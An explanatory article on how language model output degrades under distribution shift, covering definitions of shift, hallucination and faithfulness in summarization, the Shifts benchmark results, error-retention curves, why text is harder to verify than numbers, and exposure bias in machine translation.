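# How well language model outputs hold up on unfamiliar inputs, and how this is evaluated

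## Distribution shift, generated text and faithfulness

A language model assigns probabilities to text and can use them to generate new text. Developers fit it to a large collection of examples, called the training data. When the model is used on inputs that differ systematically from this data, which is called distribution shift, the quality of its output often drops. A good score on familiar data is a poor guide to whether this will happen. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023) warn in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* that models can score well by exploiting biases in a dataset, which inflates their accuracy on it.

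Summarization is a convenient task for studying the problem because anyone with the source document can check the summary against it.

### Two ways for data to shift

Each training example pairs an input X (such as a news article) with a correct output Y (such as a good summary of it). A distribution describes which pairs occur and how often. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) write $P_{tr}(X,Y)$ for the distribution behind the training data and $P_{te}(X,Y)$ for the one behind the test data. The test data are in-distribution if the two are equal and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they differ. In the in-distribution case, setting aside a random part of the dataset gives a fair test. Yu and colleagues stress that no model can cope with test data that bear no resemblance to its training data. A claim that a model "generalizes" therefore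 means little unless it specifies what kind of data the model generalizes to.

The joint distribution of inputs $X$ and outputs $Y$ factors as $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$, where $P(X)$ describes how often each input occurs and $P(Y \mid X)$ describes which outputs are correct for a given input. *LUNA* (2023), a framework for analysing language models, counts a change in either factor as a distribution shift.

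In summarization, P(X) and P(Y | X) can easily change separately. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned (further trained) a summarization model on BBC news articles, then ran it on other material, including transcripts of casual chats. Chats have several speakers, slang and no headline paragraph, so P(X) changes a lot even if the user still wants a one-sentence summary. If the articles stay the same but the house style changes, only P(Y | X) changes. XSum, the BBC dataset, pairs each article with a single sentence, whereas CNN/DailyMail, another news dataset, pairs its articles with longer story highlights. If an editor switches from the XSum style to the CNN/DailyMail style, summaries of the same BBC articles that used to be right are now too short.

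Real tests usually change both the inputs and the expected outputs. Moving an XSum model to CNN/DailyMail changes the publisher and the expected summary length, so a lower score may reflect poor handling of unfamiliar articles or just a summary in the wrong style. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, includes the scoring rule as well as the inputs in a language model's evaluation distribution. That seems right for summaries, because a score that rewards resemblance to a one-sentence reference builds in an assumption about P(Y | X), the summaries expected for a given article.

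Surveys often contrast input shift, also known as covariate shift, with label shift. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines label shift as a change in P(Y), the overall mix of outputs. This is easy to confuse with a change in P(Y | X). If a shop's reviews go from half positive to mostly positive, P(Y) has changed, though every individual review may keep the label it would have had before.

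Input shifts also vary in size and origin. Li and colleagues distinguish changes of genre (fiction to encyclopedia articles) from changes of sub-population (reviews of restaurants to reviews of films). They also count small deliberate edits, such as swapped letters, as subtle shifts around the original distribution. Ren and colleagues separate near-OOD data, such as news from another publisher, from far-OOD data, such as dialogue.

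Robustness is how little a model's quality falls when its inputs shift. The size of that fall alone is a poor guide to which model to use. If one model's score drops from 80 to 60 and another's drops from 55 to 50, the second is more robust but worse on both kinds of input. Yu and colleagues raise the same concern about training techniques that narrow the gap by lowering performance on familiar data. So neither the in-distribution score nor the OOD score is much use without the other.

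### How a conditional language model produces text

A conditional language model produces an output text y given an input text x, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes in the input and everything it has produced so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one of them (the most probable, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), appends it to the output, and repeats until it reaches a token that marks the end. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities at the individual steps:

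$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $y_t$ is the token at step $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. Each step is thus a classification problem with the vocabulary as the set of classes, and the chosen token becomes part of the input to every later step.

Perplexity turns this product into a figure that allows comparison between texts of different lengths. It takes the average log-probability per token, reverses the sign, and exponentiates:

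$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right)$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of an output, their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. A model that spread its probability evenly over four tokens at every step would get the same value. Lower perplexity means the text was more probable under the model.

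More probable under the model is all it means. Nothing in the formula compares the claims in y with the claims in x. Training doesn't fill that gap either: developers of summarization systems usually adjust the model so that it gives high probability to the words of human-written summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, point out that this does not necessarily reward a model for sticking to the document, and that a text at odds with the input can still have a respectable likelihood. (Researchers have nonetheless tried perplexity as a warning signal for unfamiliar inputs.)

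### Faithfulness, factuality and hallucination

A summary is faithful if its source document supports every claim in it. It is factual if its claims are true, whether or not the document supports them. Hallucination is generated content that the source does not support or, if the task provides no source, that the facts do not support.

Maynez and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a BBC article from before the 2016 election for mayor of London. Boiled down to three sentences, the article runs roughly like this:

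> Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London with 70% of 9,227 votes. His main rival is likely to be Labour's Sadiq Khan. The current mayor, Boris Johnson, will step down next year.

Here are four possible one-sentence summaries, judged as of the day of publication.

| Summary | Supported by the source? | True? | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsmith will be the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. | Yes | Yes | None |
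| Sadiq Khan, the current mayor, will step down next year. | No, the source contradicts it | No | Intrinsic hallucination |
| Goldsmith will stand in the 2016 London mayoral election. | No, the source gives no year | Yes | Extrinsic hallucination, factual |
| Goldsmith will stand in the 2018 London mayoral election. | No, the source gives no year | No | Extrinsic hallucination, not factual |

Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic when it misrepresents material from the document. The clearest cases contradict the document, but the category also includes claims that garble it without quite contradicting it. One system they examined produced "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which the article does not support. A hallucination is extrinsic when it adds something that is not in the document and cannot be inferred from it. The last two rows of the table show why additions are hard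 to check. The source gives no way to tell the two apart, so a reader has to look up the date of the election.

A sentence can also be faithful to its source and still be false. "Boris Johnson is the mayor of London" follows from the article but has been false since May 2016. If a source contains a misprint, a sentence that faithfully repeats it is false from the day the source is published.

Maynez and colleagues found no consensus among researchers on whether a summarizer should be allowed to add true information that is not in the source document, but they favoured factual additions that make the summary better. The journalists' own sentences in XSum contain such additions, such as "2016" in the reference summary for the Goldsmith article. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also allows that correct additions could improve a summary. The case for forbidding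 additions is practical, because a reader who has only the document cannot tell which ones are true, whatever the proportion. When Maynez and colleagues had people check the output of summarization systems of the time, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. That figure should not be applied to current models, because those systems were small by later standards and the pretrained ones among them already had the highest share of true additions.

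Outside summarization, there is even less agreement on what counts as a hallucination. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) finds no single operational definition in the field and proposes counting an unhedged statement as a hallucination if a qualified human expert judges it incoherent, incorrect or unverified. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) instead define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the input or with the model's training data, and they treat factuality separately. Suppose a user asks in late 2024, after the Paris games, where the latest Summer Olympics were held, and a model whose training data end in September 2023 answers "Tokyo". The answer is wrong, but Bang and colleagues do not call it a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. Conversely, if a user supplies a document that places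 the 2024 games in Cape Town and asks where they were held according to the document, the answer "Paris" is factually true but is a hallucination because it contradicts the input.

They also use "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the training data. The true "2016" in the table is extrinsic for Maynez and colleagues, but it would not be extrinsic under this definition if the training data contained the date. This difference alone makes it risky to compare hallucination rates across papers. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to fix this by treating all of these as errors about a reference "world", which may be a document or a knowledge base, and by asking evaluators to state which world they use. This would make the disagreements between definitions visible, though it wouldn't settle which definition is best.

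### AUROC and rank correlation

Two statistics come up whenever researchers ask how good a score is.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as an out-of-distribution (OOD) document, above a randomly chosen negative one, such as an in-distribution document. It is 1.0 when the score separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 when the score is no better than guessing.

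A rank correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the same items, such as a program's and a human reader's scores for a set of summaries. It does not depend on the size of the gaps between scores. Its value is 1 when the orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they are exactly opposite. The most common versions are Spearman's and Kendall's.

### What "out-of-distribution" means for a web-scale model

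An AUROC for OOD detection presupposes that somebody has already sorted the documents into in-distribution and OOD. For the summarizer that Ren and colleagues studied, this was easy. They had fine-tuned it on XSum, whose training part holds about 204,000 BBC articles that anyone can download and inspect. A CNN article or a chat transcript plainly came from somewhere else. (Even this model had been through an earlier round of training on web text and news. "Out-of-distribution" meant outside the fine-tuning set, and nobody was confused by that.)

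The sorting gets much harder with a model that owes most of its abilities to pretraining, the initial round of training on a very large body of text, often much of the public web. That text may include the CNN article, and perhaps its summary. Yu and colleagues observe that a drop in such a model's score measures the distance between the test data and the combined pretraining and training data, rather than the training data alone. They call designing a sound evaluation under these conditions a fundamental open problem.

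Outsiders usually cannot examine the mix of data a model was trained on, because developers seldom disclose it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they publish about their flagship models. The companies averaged 15% on five indicators for the properties of the training data (its size, languages, subject domains, outside access to it, and instructions for replicating it), and eight scored zero. No company disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests on which it reports results. Stanford CRFM's public summary of the project, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), describes training data as opaque in all three editions since 2023.

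One response is to define out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs separately for each stage of training, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*. Developers train current models in stages, each with its own data: pretraining, then fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and responses, then further training on data such as human preferences. Wang, Liu and colleagues call an input x OOD with respect to stage k if it is improbable under that stage's data, for example if $p_{\mathcal{D}^{(k)}}(x)$ is below some threshold $\tau_k$. An input can therefore be OOD for one stage but not for another. Their example is a coding instruction in an unusual format. Pretraining may have covered everything needed to answer it, but the instruction data contained nothing in that format, so the model fails to follow the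 instruction even though it has the knowledge. A request to summarize a chat transcript could also be familiar from pretraining but unlike anything in the instruction data.

This adds clarity, but outsiders can't use it as a test. Computing $p_{\mathcal{D}^{(k)}}(x)$ requires at least a representative sample of the stage's data, and Wang and colleagues say that pretraining data is often only partly observable or not observable at all.

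Other researchers work around the problem, though every workaround has drawbacks. The cleanest is to train a model from scratch on data that the experimenter controls. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained models on TinyStories, a corpus of simple machine-written stories that should contain no typos, and then put typos into a chosen percentage of the words in the test inputs. This makes the shift certain and adjustable. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) also trained models from scratch, to rule out leakage of test data into training. But these results are about small models in artificial settings, and a model pretrained on the web would already be very familiar with typos.

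An easier option is to collect texts that appeared after the model's training data end. *LUNA* describes this practice and notes that newer models soon have training data that extend past the dates of the collected texts. A recent date also guarantees only that the exact text is new, not that it is unusual. Next month's football report will look much like last month's. Bang and colleagues instead use two extreme cases in which guesses about training data are fairly safe. They take questions from Wikipedia, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it, and they ask about things that do not exist, such as an invented bookshop in Hong Kong, which no training set should contain.

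The last option defines OOD by the application instead of the training data. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) considers a general definition for large language models very difficult, if not impossible, but a definition for a specific application feasible: an input is OOD if it is irrelevant to the main task or far from the inputs that normally arrive. A hospital that summarizes discharge letters can therefore flag a legal contract without knowing what was in the pretraining data. But the flag only shows that the contract is unusual for the hospital. The model's pretraining data may well include thousands of contracts, and the model may summarize this one better than the letters.

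## Why errors in text are harder to check than errors in numbers

If a hospital's model summarizes a legal contract, someone has to read the contract to find out whether the summary is right. A prediction of tomorrow's temperature is easier to check, because it only takes a thermometer reading the next day.

### Weather and translation in one benchmark

In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) tested numeric and textual output with the same procedure. Their dataset comes from three services of the technology company Yandex: weather forecasting, translation and self-driving cars. For each task, they trained models on one kind of data, then tested them on data that matched it and on data chosen to differ from it. The models are five years old and their scores are out of date, but the design still allows a useful comparison.

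In the weather task, a program predicts the air temperature two metres above the ground at a given place and time, and also picks one of nine classes of cloud and precipitation. Its training data run from September 2018 to early April 2019 and cover tropical, dry and mild temperate climates. The shifted evaluation set covers snowy and polar climates from mid-May to early July 2019. The correct answers come from about 8,000 weather stations, each reporting roughly every three hours.

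The translation task is English to Russian, and the models learned from 62 million sentence pairs, mostly parliamentary and news text. The matched evaluation set has 3,000 sentences of news, and the shifted one has 3,063 sentences from Reddit, with slang, typos, missing punctuation and emojis. The Reddit comments had no Russian versions, so editors corrected the English before expert translators translated it.

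These are the results for ensembles, which combine the predictions of several separately trained models:

| Measure | Matched data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, root mean squared error (RMSE) | 1.52 °C | 2.37 °C |
| Temperature, mean absolute error | 1.11 °C | 1.75 °C |
| Precipitation class, accuracy | 68.2% | 46.7% |
| Translation, BLEU | 30.08 | 21.54 |
| Translation, eGLEU | 30.88 | 23.60 |

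RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives extra weight to large errors. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a set of translations shares with reference translations, on a scale from 0 to 100. GLEU is a similar score that also works for single sentences. eGLEU is the average GLEU score of the model's candidate translations, weighted by the model's confidence in each.

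Unfamiliarity is only part of the reason everything got worse. In a further experiment, Malinin and colleagues added training data from the missing climates and months, a condition they label "no shift". The error on the same shifted set was still 2.04 degrees, so only 0.33 degrees of the original 0.85-degree rise went away. Temperatures in those places and months seem harder to predict even for a model that has seen such conditions. A gap between two test sets mixes difficulty with unfamiliarity, and the two can't be separated without a control like this one.

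### Why the percentages cannot be compared

We can't conclude from a 56% rise in RMSE and a 28% fall in BLEU that translation held up about twice as well as forecasting, because both percentages depend on the scale used to measure performance. Mean squared error, which is RMSE without the square root, rises by 143% on the same forecasts. For some of their analyses, Malinin and colleagues turn eGLEU into an error by subtracting it from 100. This error rises by 11%, from 69.12 to 76.40, while eGLEU itself falls by 24% on the same translations and references.

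Interpreting a percentage change requires knowing where the scale's zero is and what one unit means. Temperature error is measured in degrees, and zero means a perfect forecast. Malinin and colleagues count a forecast as acceptable if it is within one degree, reasoning that most people cannot feel a smaller difference. A BLEU score of 100 requires matching the reference translation word for word. Even a second expert translator would fall well short of that, so it is unclear how far a score of 30 is from the best anyone could do.

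Differences in BLEU score are also hard to interpret. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) cites earlier research on pairs of translation systems that were 3 to 5 BLEU points apart. For a quarter of these pairs, human judges either saw no significant difference or preferred the system with the lower score. The paper's own data include 203 pairs in which people significantly preferred the lower-scoring system. The median gap in those pairs was 1.3 points, although researchers have commonly treated gaps of one or two points as reliable.

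Newer scores still have this problem. COMET uses a trained model to rate translations and agrees better with people, but *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) warns that differences in COMET scores are not comparable if they start from different base scores or come from different language pairs. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) ask how many points of each metric must separate two systems before people notice a difference. This helps interpret score gaps between systems, but the drop in the Shifts data is a gap between one system's scores on two different sets of sentences.

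### Error-retention curves

A model that makes more errors on unfamiliar inputs can still be useful if it signals which outputs to distrust. Malinin and colleagues therefore wanted to assess the errors and the warning signal together, and used error-retention curves to do so. The procedure is as follows:

1. The model makes a prediction for every test item, along with a score for how uncertain it is.
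2. The evaluator sorts the items from most to least uncertain.
3. Starting with the most uncertain item, the evaluator replaces the model's predictions with the correct answers, which have zero error.
4. After each replacement, the evaluator computes the average error over the whole test set.
5. The curve plots this average against the fraction of the model's own predictions that remain.

Suppose four temperature forecasts are off by 3, 2, 1 and 0 degrees. The squared errors are 9, 4, 1 and 0, and their average is 3.5. If the model assigns the highest uncertainty to its worst forecast, the first replacement reduces the 9 to 0 and the average falls to 5/4 = 1.25. If it assigns the highest uncertainty to the forecast that was already perfect, the first replacement leaves the average at 3.5.

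| Share of the model's forecasts kept | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, best possible order | 3.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Average error, worst possible order | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.25 | 2.25 | 0 |

The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. A model can lower the area by making smaller errors or by being more uncertain where its errors are larger. A random order gives, on average, a straight line down to zero and an area of half the average error.

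Comparing the actual area with the area a random order would give shows how much the uncertainty scores helped. On the combined matched and shifted weather data, the ensemble's mean squared error is about 4.0, so a random order would give an area of 2.0. The actual area is 1.335, a third lower. For translation, the average eGLEU error is 72.8, so a random order would give 36.4. The actual area is 34.57, only 5% lower.

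The translation model's uncertainty scores look nearly useless by this measure, probably in part because of the measure itself. Malinin and colleagues point out that if most errors are of similar size, the curve reflects the overall error much more than the quality of the uncertainty scores. When even good translations are scored as having large errors, there is little to gain from finding the bad ones. Malinin and colleagues propose adding a second curve that measures only how well the uncertainty scores separate acceptable predictions from unacceptable ones.

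The evaluator also needs a correct answer for every replacement. For temperature, this is the weather station's reading, and for translation, it is the reference translation. The reference gets an error of zero because the score compares it with itself, while an equally good translation by someone else would get a substantial error.

Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, raise another limitation, which applies to numbers too. The curve depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores, so dividing all of a weather model's scores by ten would not change it. They suggest also checking that the ratio of the actual error size to the size the model predicts is close to one.

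### What makes a text hard to check

Summaries are hard to score because no simple rule separates the good ones from the bad ones. The difficulty of scoring text is often attributed to the number of good answers, since an article has many good summaries and an English sentence has many good Russian translations, but that can't be the whole reason. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of the task "Generate an odd number", which has endless correct answers, any of which can be checked by dividing by two.

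Text also has no natural measure of distance from the right answer. With numbers, a forecast of 23 degrees is closer to a true value of 20 than a forecast of 26 is. But a summary of the article about the London mayoral race that puts the election in 2018 instead of 2016 differs from a correct one by a single character, while a good paraphrase may share hardly any words with it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) counts an output as acceptable if its total error, under a chosen distance d, stays within a budget η. If d requires an exact match, one different token makes the output fail, whereas if d tracks meaning, the output fails only once the model has committed to a meaning from which it cannot get back to the intended one. The second version is clearly the one we want for summaries, but most of the difficulty for the evaluator is finding a way to compute d.

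Fluency makes errors in text even harder to notice. People take clumsy writing as a sign of a careless source, and a fluent model removes that cue even when its claims are false, as in a smooth but wrong translation. An incorrect forecast of 26 degrees doesn't look wrong either, but nobody judges a forecast by how well the digits read, so readers lose no such cue.

A weather forecast can be checked against later readings, but no later event shows whether a summary was faithful. Weather stations record these readings routinely, and the shifted weather set contains 576,626 of them. Experts had to translate each of the 3,063 Reddit sentences, and each result is only one acceptable translation, so a model's translation can differ from it and still be correct.

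### Several claims in one output

A summary usually makes several claims, and one false claim can be enough to mislead. If each of n sentences is correct with probability p, and errors in different sentences are independent, the chance that the whole summary is correct is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^n$$

With ten sentences, 98% accuracy per sentence gives $0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$, so 82% of the summaries are wholly correct. At 95% per sentence, only 60% are. A fall of three points in the accuracy of sentences thus costs 22 points in the accuracy of summaries. (This uses the strictest way of combining sentences, in which one error fails the summary.)

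The share of summaries that are wholly correct depends heavily on whether errors are independent. Suppose a model writes ten-sentence summaries and gets every sentence right for 90% of documents, but gets half the sentences wrong for the other 10%. Its accuracy per sentence is still 95%, but about 90% of its summaries are wholly correct, rather than the 60% expected if errors were independent, because the errors are concentrated in a few summaries. In general, if each of ten sentences is correct 95% of the time, the share of wholly correct summaries can be anywhere from 50% (if no summary has more than one error) to 95% (if every summary with an error has all ten sentences wrong). Assuming independence gives a figure near the low end of that range.

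Under distribution shift, errors seem likely to cluster in a few documents, since an unfamiliar document can cause a model to make mistakes in every sentence. Clustered errors would also be easier to manage, because a hospital could carefully check the few summaries of unusual documents. That would not help if about one sentence in ten were wrong and the errors could be in any summary.

According to a well-known pessimistic argument, if each token is wrong with probability e, a text of n tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which goes to zero as the text gets longer. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that errors are not spread evenly across tokens. In the studies they draw on, only about 5% to 10% of tokens really depend on distant context, and the rest become more predictable as the text goes on. They conclude that the probability of a correct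 text falls more slowly than the formula implies.

The formula can also overestimate accuracy. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on long, repetitive tasks with a single correct output. Accuracy on whole sequences stayed almost perfect up to a certain length, then dropped to zero faster than independent errors would predict. Although these tasks are very different from summarization, they are a reason not to apply a per-sentence accuracy from short summaries to long ones, because p may depend on n.

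A ten-day temperature forecast and a written summary can each contain several errors. Comparing the forecast with ten thermometer readings shows which days were wrong and by how much. The summary is harder to check because one sentence may contain three claims, so evaluators don't start with an agreed list of claims to check.

### Numbers that resist checking and text that does not

Many cases don't fit this contrast between numbers and text. A forecast of the world's average temperature in 2060 is a number, but nobody can check it until that year is over. Computer programs are text, and anyone can test one by running it.

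Checking even an ordinary weather forecast is less simple than reading a thermometer. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of record-breaking heat in 2022. In a leading physics-based ensemble, every forecast was too cool for 39% to 45% of the records that occurred. For WeatherNext 2, an AI ensemble, the figure was 9% to 17%. The AI ensemble thus performed strongly on heat beyond the historical record, and weather station readings confirmed the AI models' advantage.

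But the choice of reference data can affect how forecasts are judged. For a worldwide comparison, researchers usually check forecasts against a gridded reconstruction of the atmosphere, which blends observations with a weather model. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) used two such datasets and found that the ranking of models on single-value forecasts for 2020 can reverse when only the reference dataset changes.

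Van Velthoven and colleagues also describe a problem with selecting cases by their outcome. Suppose a forecaster always gives the true average of what could happen. If we look only at days that turned out to be record-breaking, those forecasts will be too low, because we have picked the days on which the outcome was far above average. They make this point against Zhang and colleagues, who had concluded earlier in 2026 that AI weather models are structurally limited in extrapolating beyond past records. A later observation therefore doesn't settle every dispute, but it does make the dispute easy to investigate, because anyone with the forecasts can change the reference data or the selection rule and recompute the scores.

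Numeric tasks can also have several reasonable answers, as in predicting where cars will go. In the third Shifts task, models are given five seconds of traffic and predict the next five. They are trained on dry-weather scenes from Moscow, and the shifted evaluation set comes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor and includes rain and snow. A car at a T-junction may turn left or right, so the models predict up to five paths. The choice of score matters, much as it does in translation. On the shifted data, one type of model does better when the score uses only the predicted path closest to the car's actual path, and the other does better when the score averages over all the predicted paths, weighted by the model's confidence. But the predictions can still be checked against a recording of the path the car took.

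De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, exploit the fact that such recordings come with their own answers. Their system takes the path that a car has already driven, predicts the second half from the first, and compares the prediction with what happened. It then measures how strongly this error pulls on the network's internal values, and uses the result to flag unfamiliar scenes. On the Shifts driving data this gives an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.57 for the best earlier method they compare. Interestingly, the error on its own gives only 0.51, or almost pure guessing, so being able to check a prediction doesn't automatically reveal that the input is unfamiliar. (The study measures the detection of shift. It does not show that the predicted paths became more accurate.)

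A language model that writes numbers is the best test of this contrast. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models be a Cardinality Estimator?*, fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, to estimate how many rows a database query will return. Databases need such estimates to plan how to run a query quickly. The model writes its estimate one digit at a time, the same way it would write a summary. The output is technically text, but anyone can check it exactly by running the query and counting the rows.

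Liu and colleagues score an estimate $\hat{c}$ of a true count $c$ by its Q-error:

$$\text{Q-error} = \max\left(\frac{\hat{c}}{c}, \frac{c}{\hat{c}}\right)$$

A perfect estimate has a Q-error of 1, and an estimate ten times too high or too low has a Q-error of 10. On queries about a film database that resembled the training queries, the model's median Q-error was 1.60, and 99% of its estimates had a Q-error of at most about 21. The researchers then trained it on queries with fewer than three joins (operations that combine tables) and tested it on queries with more than three. The median rose to 9.10 and the 99th percentile to about 7,165. At that error, a query that returns 1,000 rows could get an estimate of about seven million.

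As with the polar temperatures, the raw drop in accuracy overstates the effect of unfamiliarity, since the two experiments used different sets of queries. The built-in estimator of PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, relies on simple statistics and learns nothing from example queries, yet its median Q-error also rose from 1.95 to 30.48. Queries with many joins are evidently much harder in general, and the language model handled them better than PostgreSQL did.

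Because the answer is a number, the system of Liu and colleagues can also compare it with another estimator's figure and have the model try again if the two are too far apart. "Too far apart" is much harder to define for two summaries. The system's check misses errors that both estimators share, and the researchers suspect that their model inherits some biases from the estimators whose figures are in its prompt.

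The important difference is whether someone can check the output easily and reliably, which varies within each format. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares tasks on this basis. A Sudoku can take very long to solve but little time to check, while checking a recalled fact takes essentially the same knowledge as recalling it. For code, the difficulty also depends on which property is being checked. Running a program on test inputs shows whether it gives the right results for them, but *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) notes that showing that it has no security flaws can take exhaustive formal proofs or a full audit.

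Checking whether a summary is faithful to its source document is easier than checking a recalled fact, because the source contains everything the checker needs. It is still harder than checking a completed Sudoku, because the checker has to understand both texts, and it takes more time as the document gets longer. Carefully checking a summary of a forty-page contract may take longer than writing the summary by hand.

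## How text generators go wrong on unfamiliar inputs

On unfamiliar inputs, neural text generators often write fluent text that has little to do with the source. Such errors are harder to catch than obvious ones like garbled sentences. Machine translation researchers had collected individual examples for years before anyone counted how often this happened.

### Fluent translations of something else

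Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained two German-to-English systems on medical text. One was a neural network that worked as a conditional language model, and the other was an older kind of system, a statistical one that assembles a translation from short phrases. They tested both systems on more medical text and on four unfamiliar kinds of text: software texts, the Koran, laws and film subtitles.

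On medical text, the statistical system had a BLEU score of 58.4 and the neural system 61.5. On unfamiliar text, they averaged 11.8 and 11.7, but their errors were very different. Given the German for "But be subtle about it", the neural system wrote "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment".

To count such cases, the paper's main author rated a random sample of 100 sentence pairs per domain without knowing which system had produced each translation. He rated fluency from the translation alone and adequacy (whether the translation conveys the content of the source) with the source alongside, each on a three-level scale. The translations he rated included human references as a control. Müller and colleagues counted a translation as a hallucination if it was inadequate and at least partially fluent, a narrower definition than the usual one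 for summaries.

| Hallucinated translations | Medical text | Unfamiliar text (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 2% | 2% |
| Statistical system | 1% | 4% |
| Neural system | 2% | 35% |

A single rater is a weak basis for exact percentages, but one person's taste is unlikely to explain a difference between 4% and 35%. The statistical system wasn't a better translator. Only 2% of its Koran translations were fluent, compared with 36% of the neural system's, so a reader could usually see that something had gone wrong.

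Some of the drop in BLEU reflects harder text. When Müller and colleagues trained the neural system on all five domains, its score on laws rose from 25.3 to 62.3, about the same as on medical text. They conclude that the unfamiliar test sets were not inherently more difficult. That seems right for laws, but the system still scored only 15.9 on the Koran and 18.5 on subtitles. Unknown words alone can't explain the failures, since the software texts had slightly more of them than the Koran or the subtitles but got much higher scores.

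Müller and colleagues attribute the difference between the systems to how they produce a translation. A statistical system has to account for the whole source sentence, but a neural system doesn't, because it is a language model of English that takes the German sentence as an additional input. If the German sentence is too unlike the training data, the neural system can generate plausible English almost independently of it.

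### Exposure bias

One possible reason for this is a mismatch between training and use. In training, the model predicts each token of the reference translation from the source and from the earlier tokens of that same reference. The loss for one example is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where the prefix $y_{<t}$ always comes from the human translation. In use there is no human translation, so $y_{<t}$ is whatever the model has written so far. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to correct prefixes. A correct prefix is a very good guide to the next token, so the model can learn to rely on it too much and on the source too little.

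Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, give an example that shows how this might play out. A German sentence from the Koran tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth. Their medical translation model wrote "Do not drive or use machines". The first two words are a reasonable start, since the source does contain a prohibition. But in medical leaflets "Do not" often leads to a warning about driving, and the rest of the sentence follows the leaflets instead of the source. Müller and colleagues had a similar case, in which a comparison with "Chinese production" turned into one with a "Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell", a standard laboratory cell line. (Summarizers do this too: the BBC-trained model of Ren and colleagues sometimes summarized unfamiliar documents as "All images are copyrighted".)

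Wang and Sennrich tested the role of exposure bias with minimum risk training, which lets the model learn from its own outputs. They first trained a model in the usual way on the same medical data, then continued as follows:

1. The model writes four translations of a training sentence.
2. The program compares each translation $\tilde{y}$ with the reference $y$ and computes a loss $\Delta(\tilde{y}, y)$, which is one minus a smoothed BLEU score.
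3. Training adjusts the model to reduce the expected loss, or risk:

$$\text{risk} = \sum_{\tilde{y}} \tilde{P}(\tilde{y} \mid x)\,\Delta(\tilde{y}, y)$$

Here $\tilde{P}$ is the model's probability for each translation, rescaled so that the four probabilities add up to 1. If the four losses are 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8 and the translations are equally probable, the risk is 0.6. If the probability of the best translation rises to 0.4 and the others fall to 0.2 each, the risk falls to 0.52.

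They did this for two starting models, one trained with label smoothing (a technique that discourages a model from putting all its probability on one token) and one without. Two German speakers rated 500 translations of unfamiliar text per system, using Müller and colleagues' definition.

| Starting model | Hallucinations, unfamiliar text | BLEU, unfamiliar text | BLEU, medical text |
|---|---|---|---|
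| Without label smoothing | 35% → 29% | 9.7 → 10.2 | 58.3 → 58.4 |
| With label smoothing | 33% → 26% | 11.2 → 12.0 | 58.9 → 58.8 |

Both reductions in hallucinations are statistically significant. A test on medical text alone would not have shown the benefit of minimum risk training, which appeared only on unfamiliar text.

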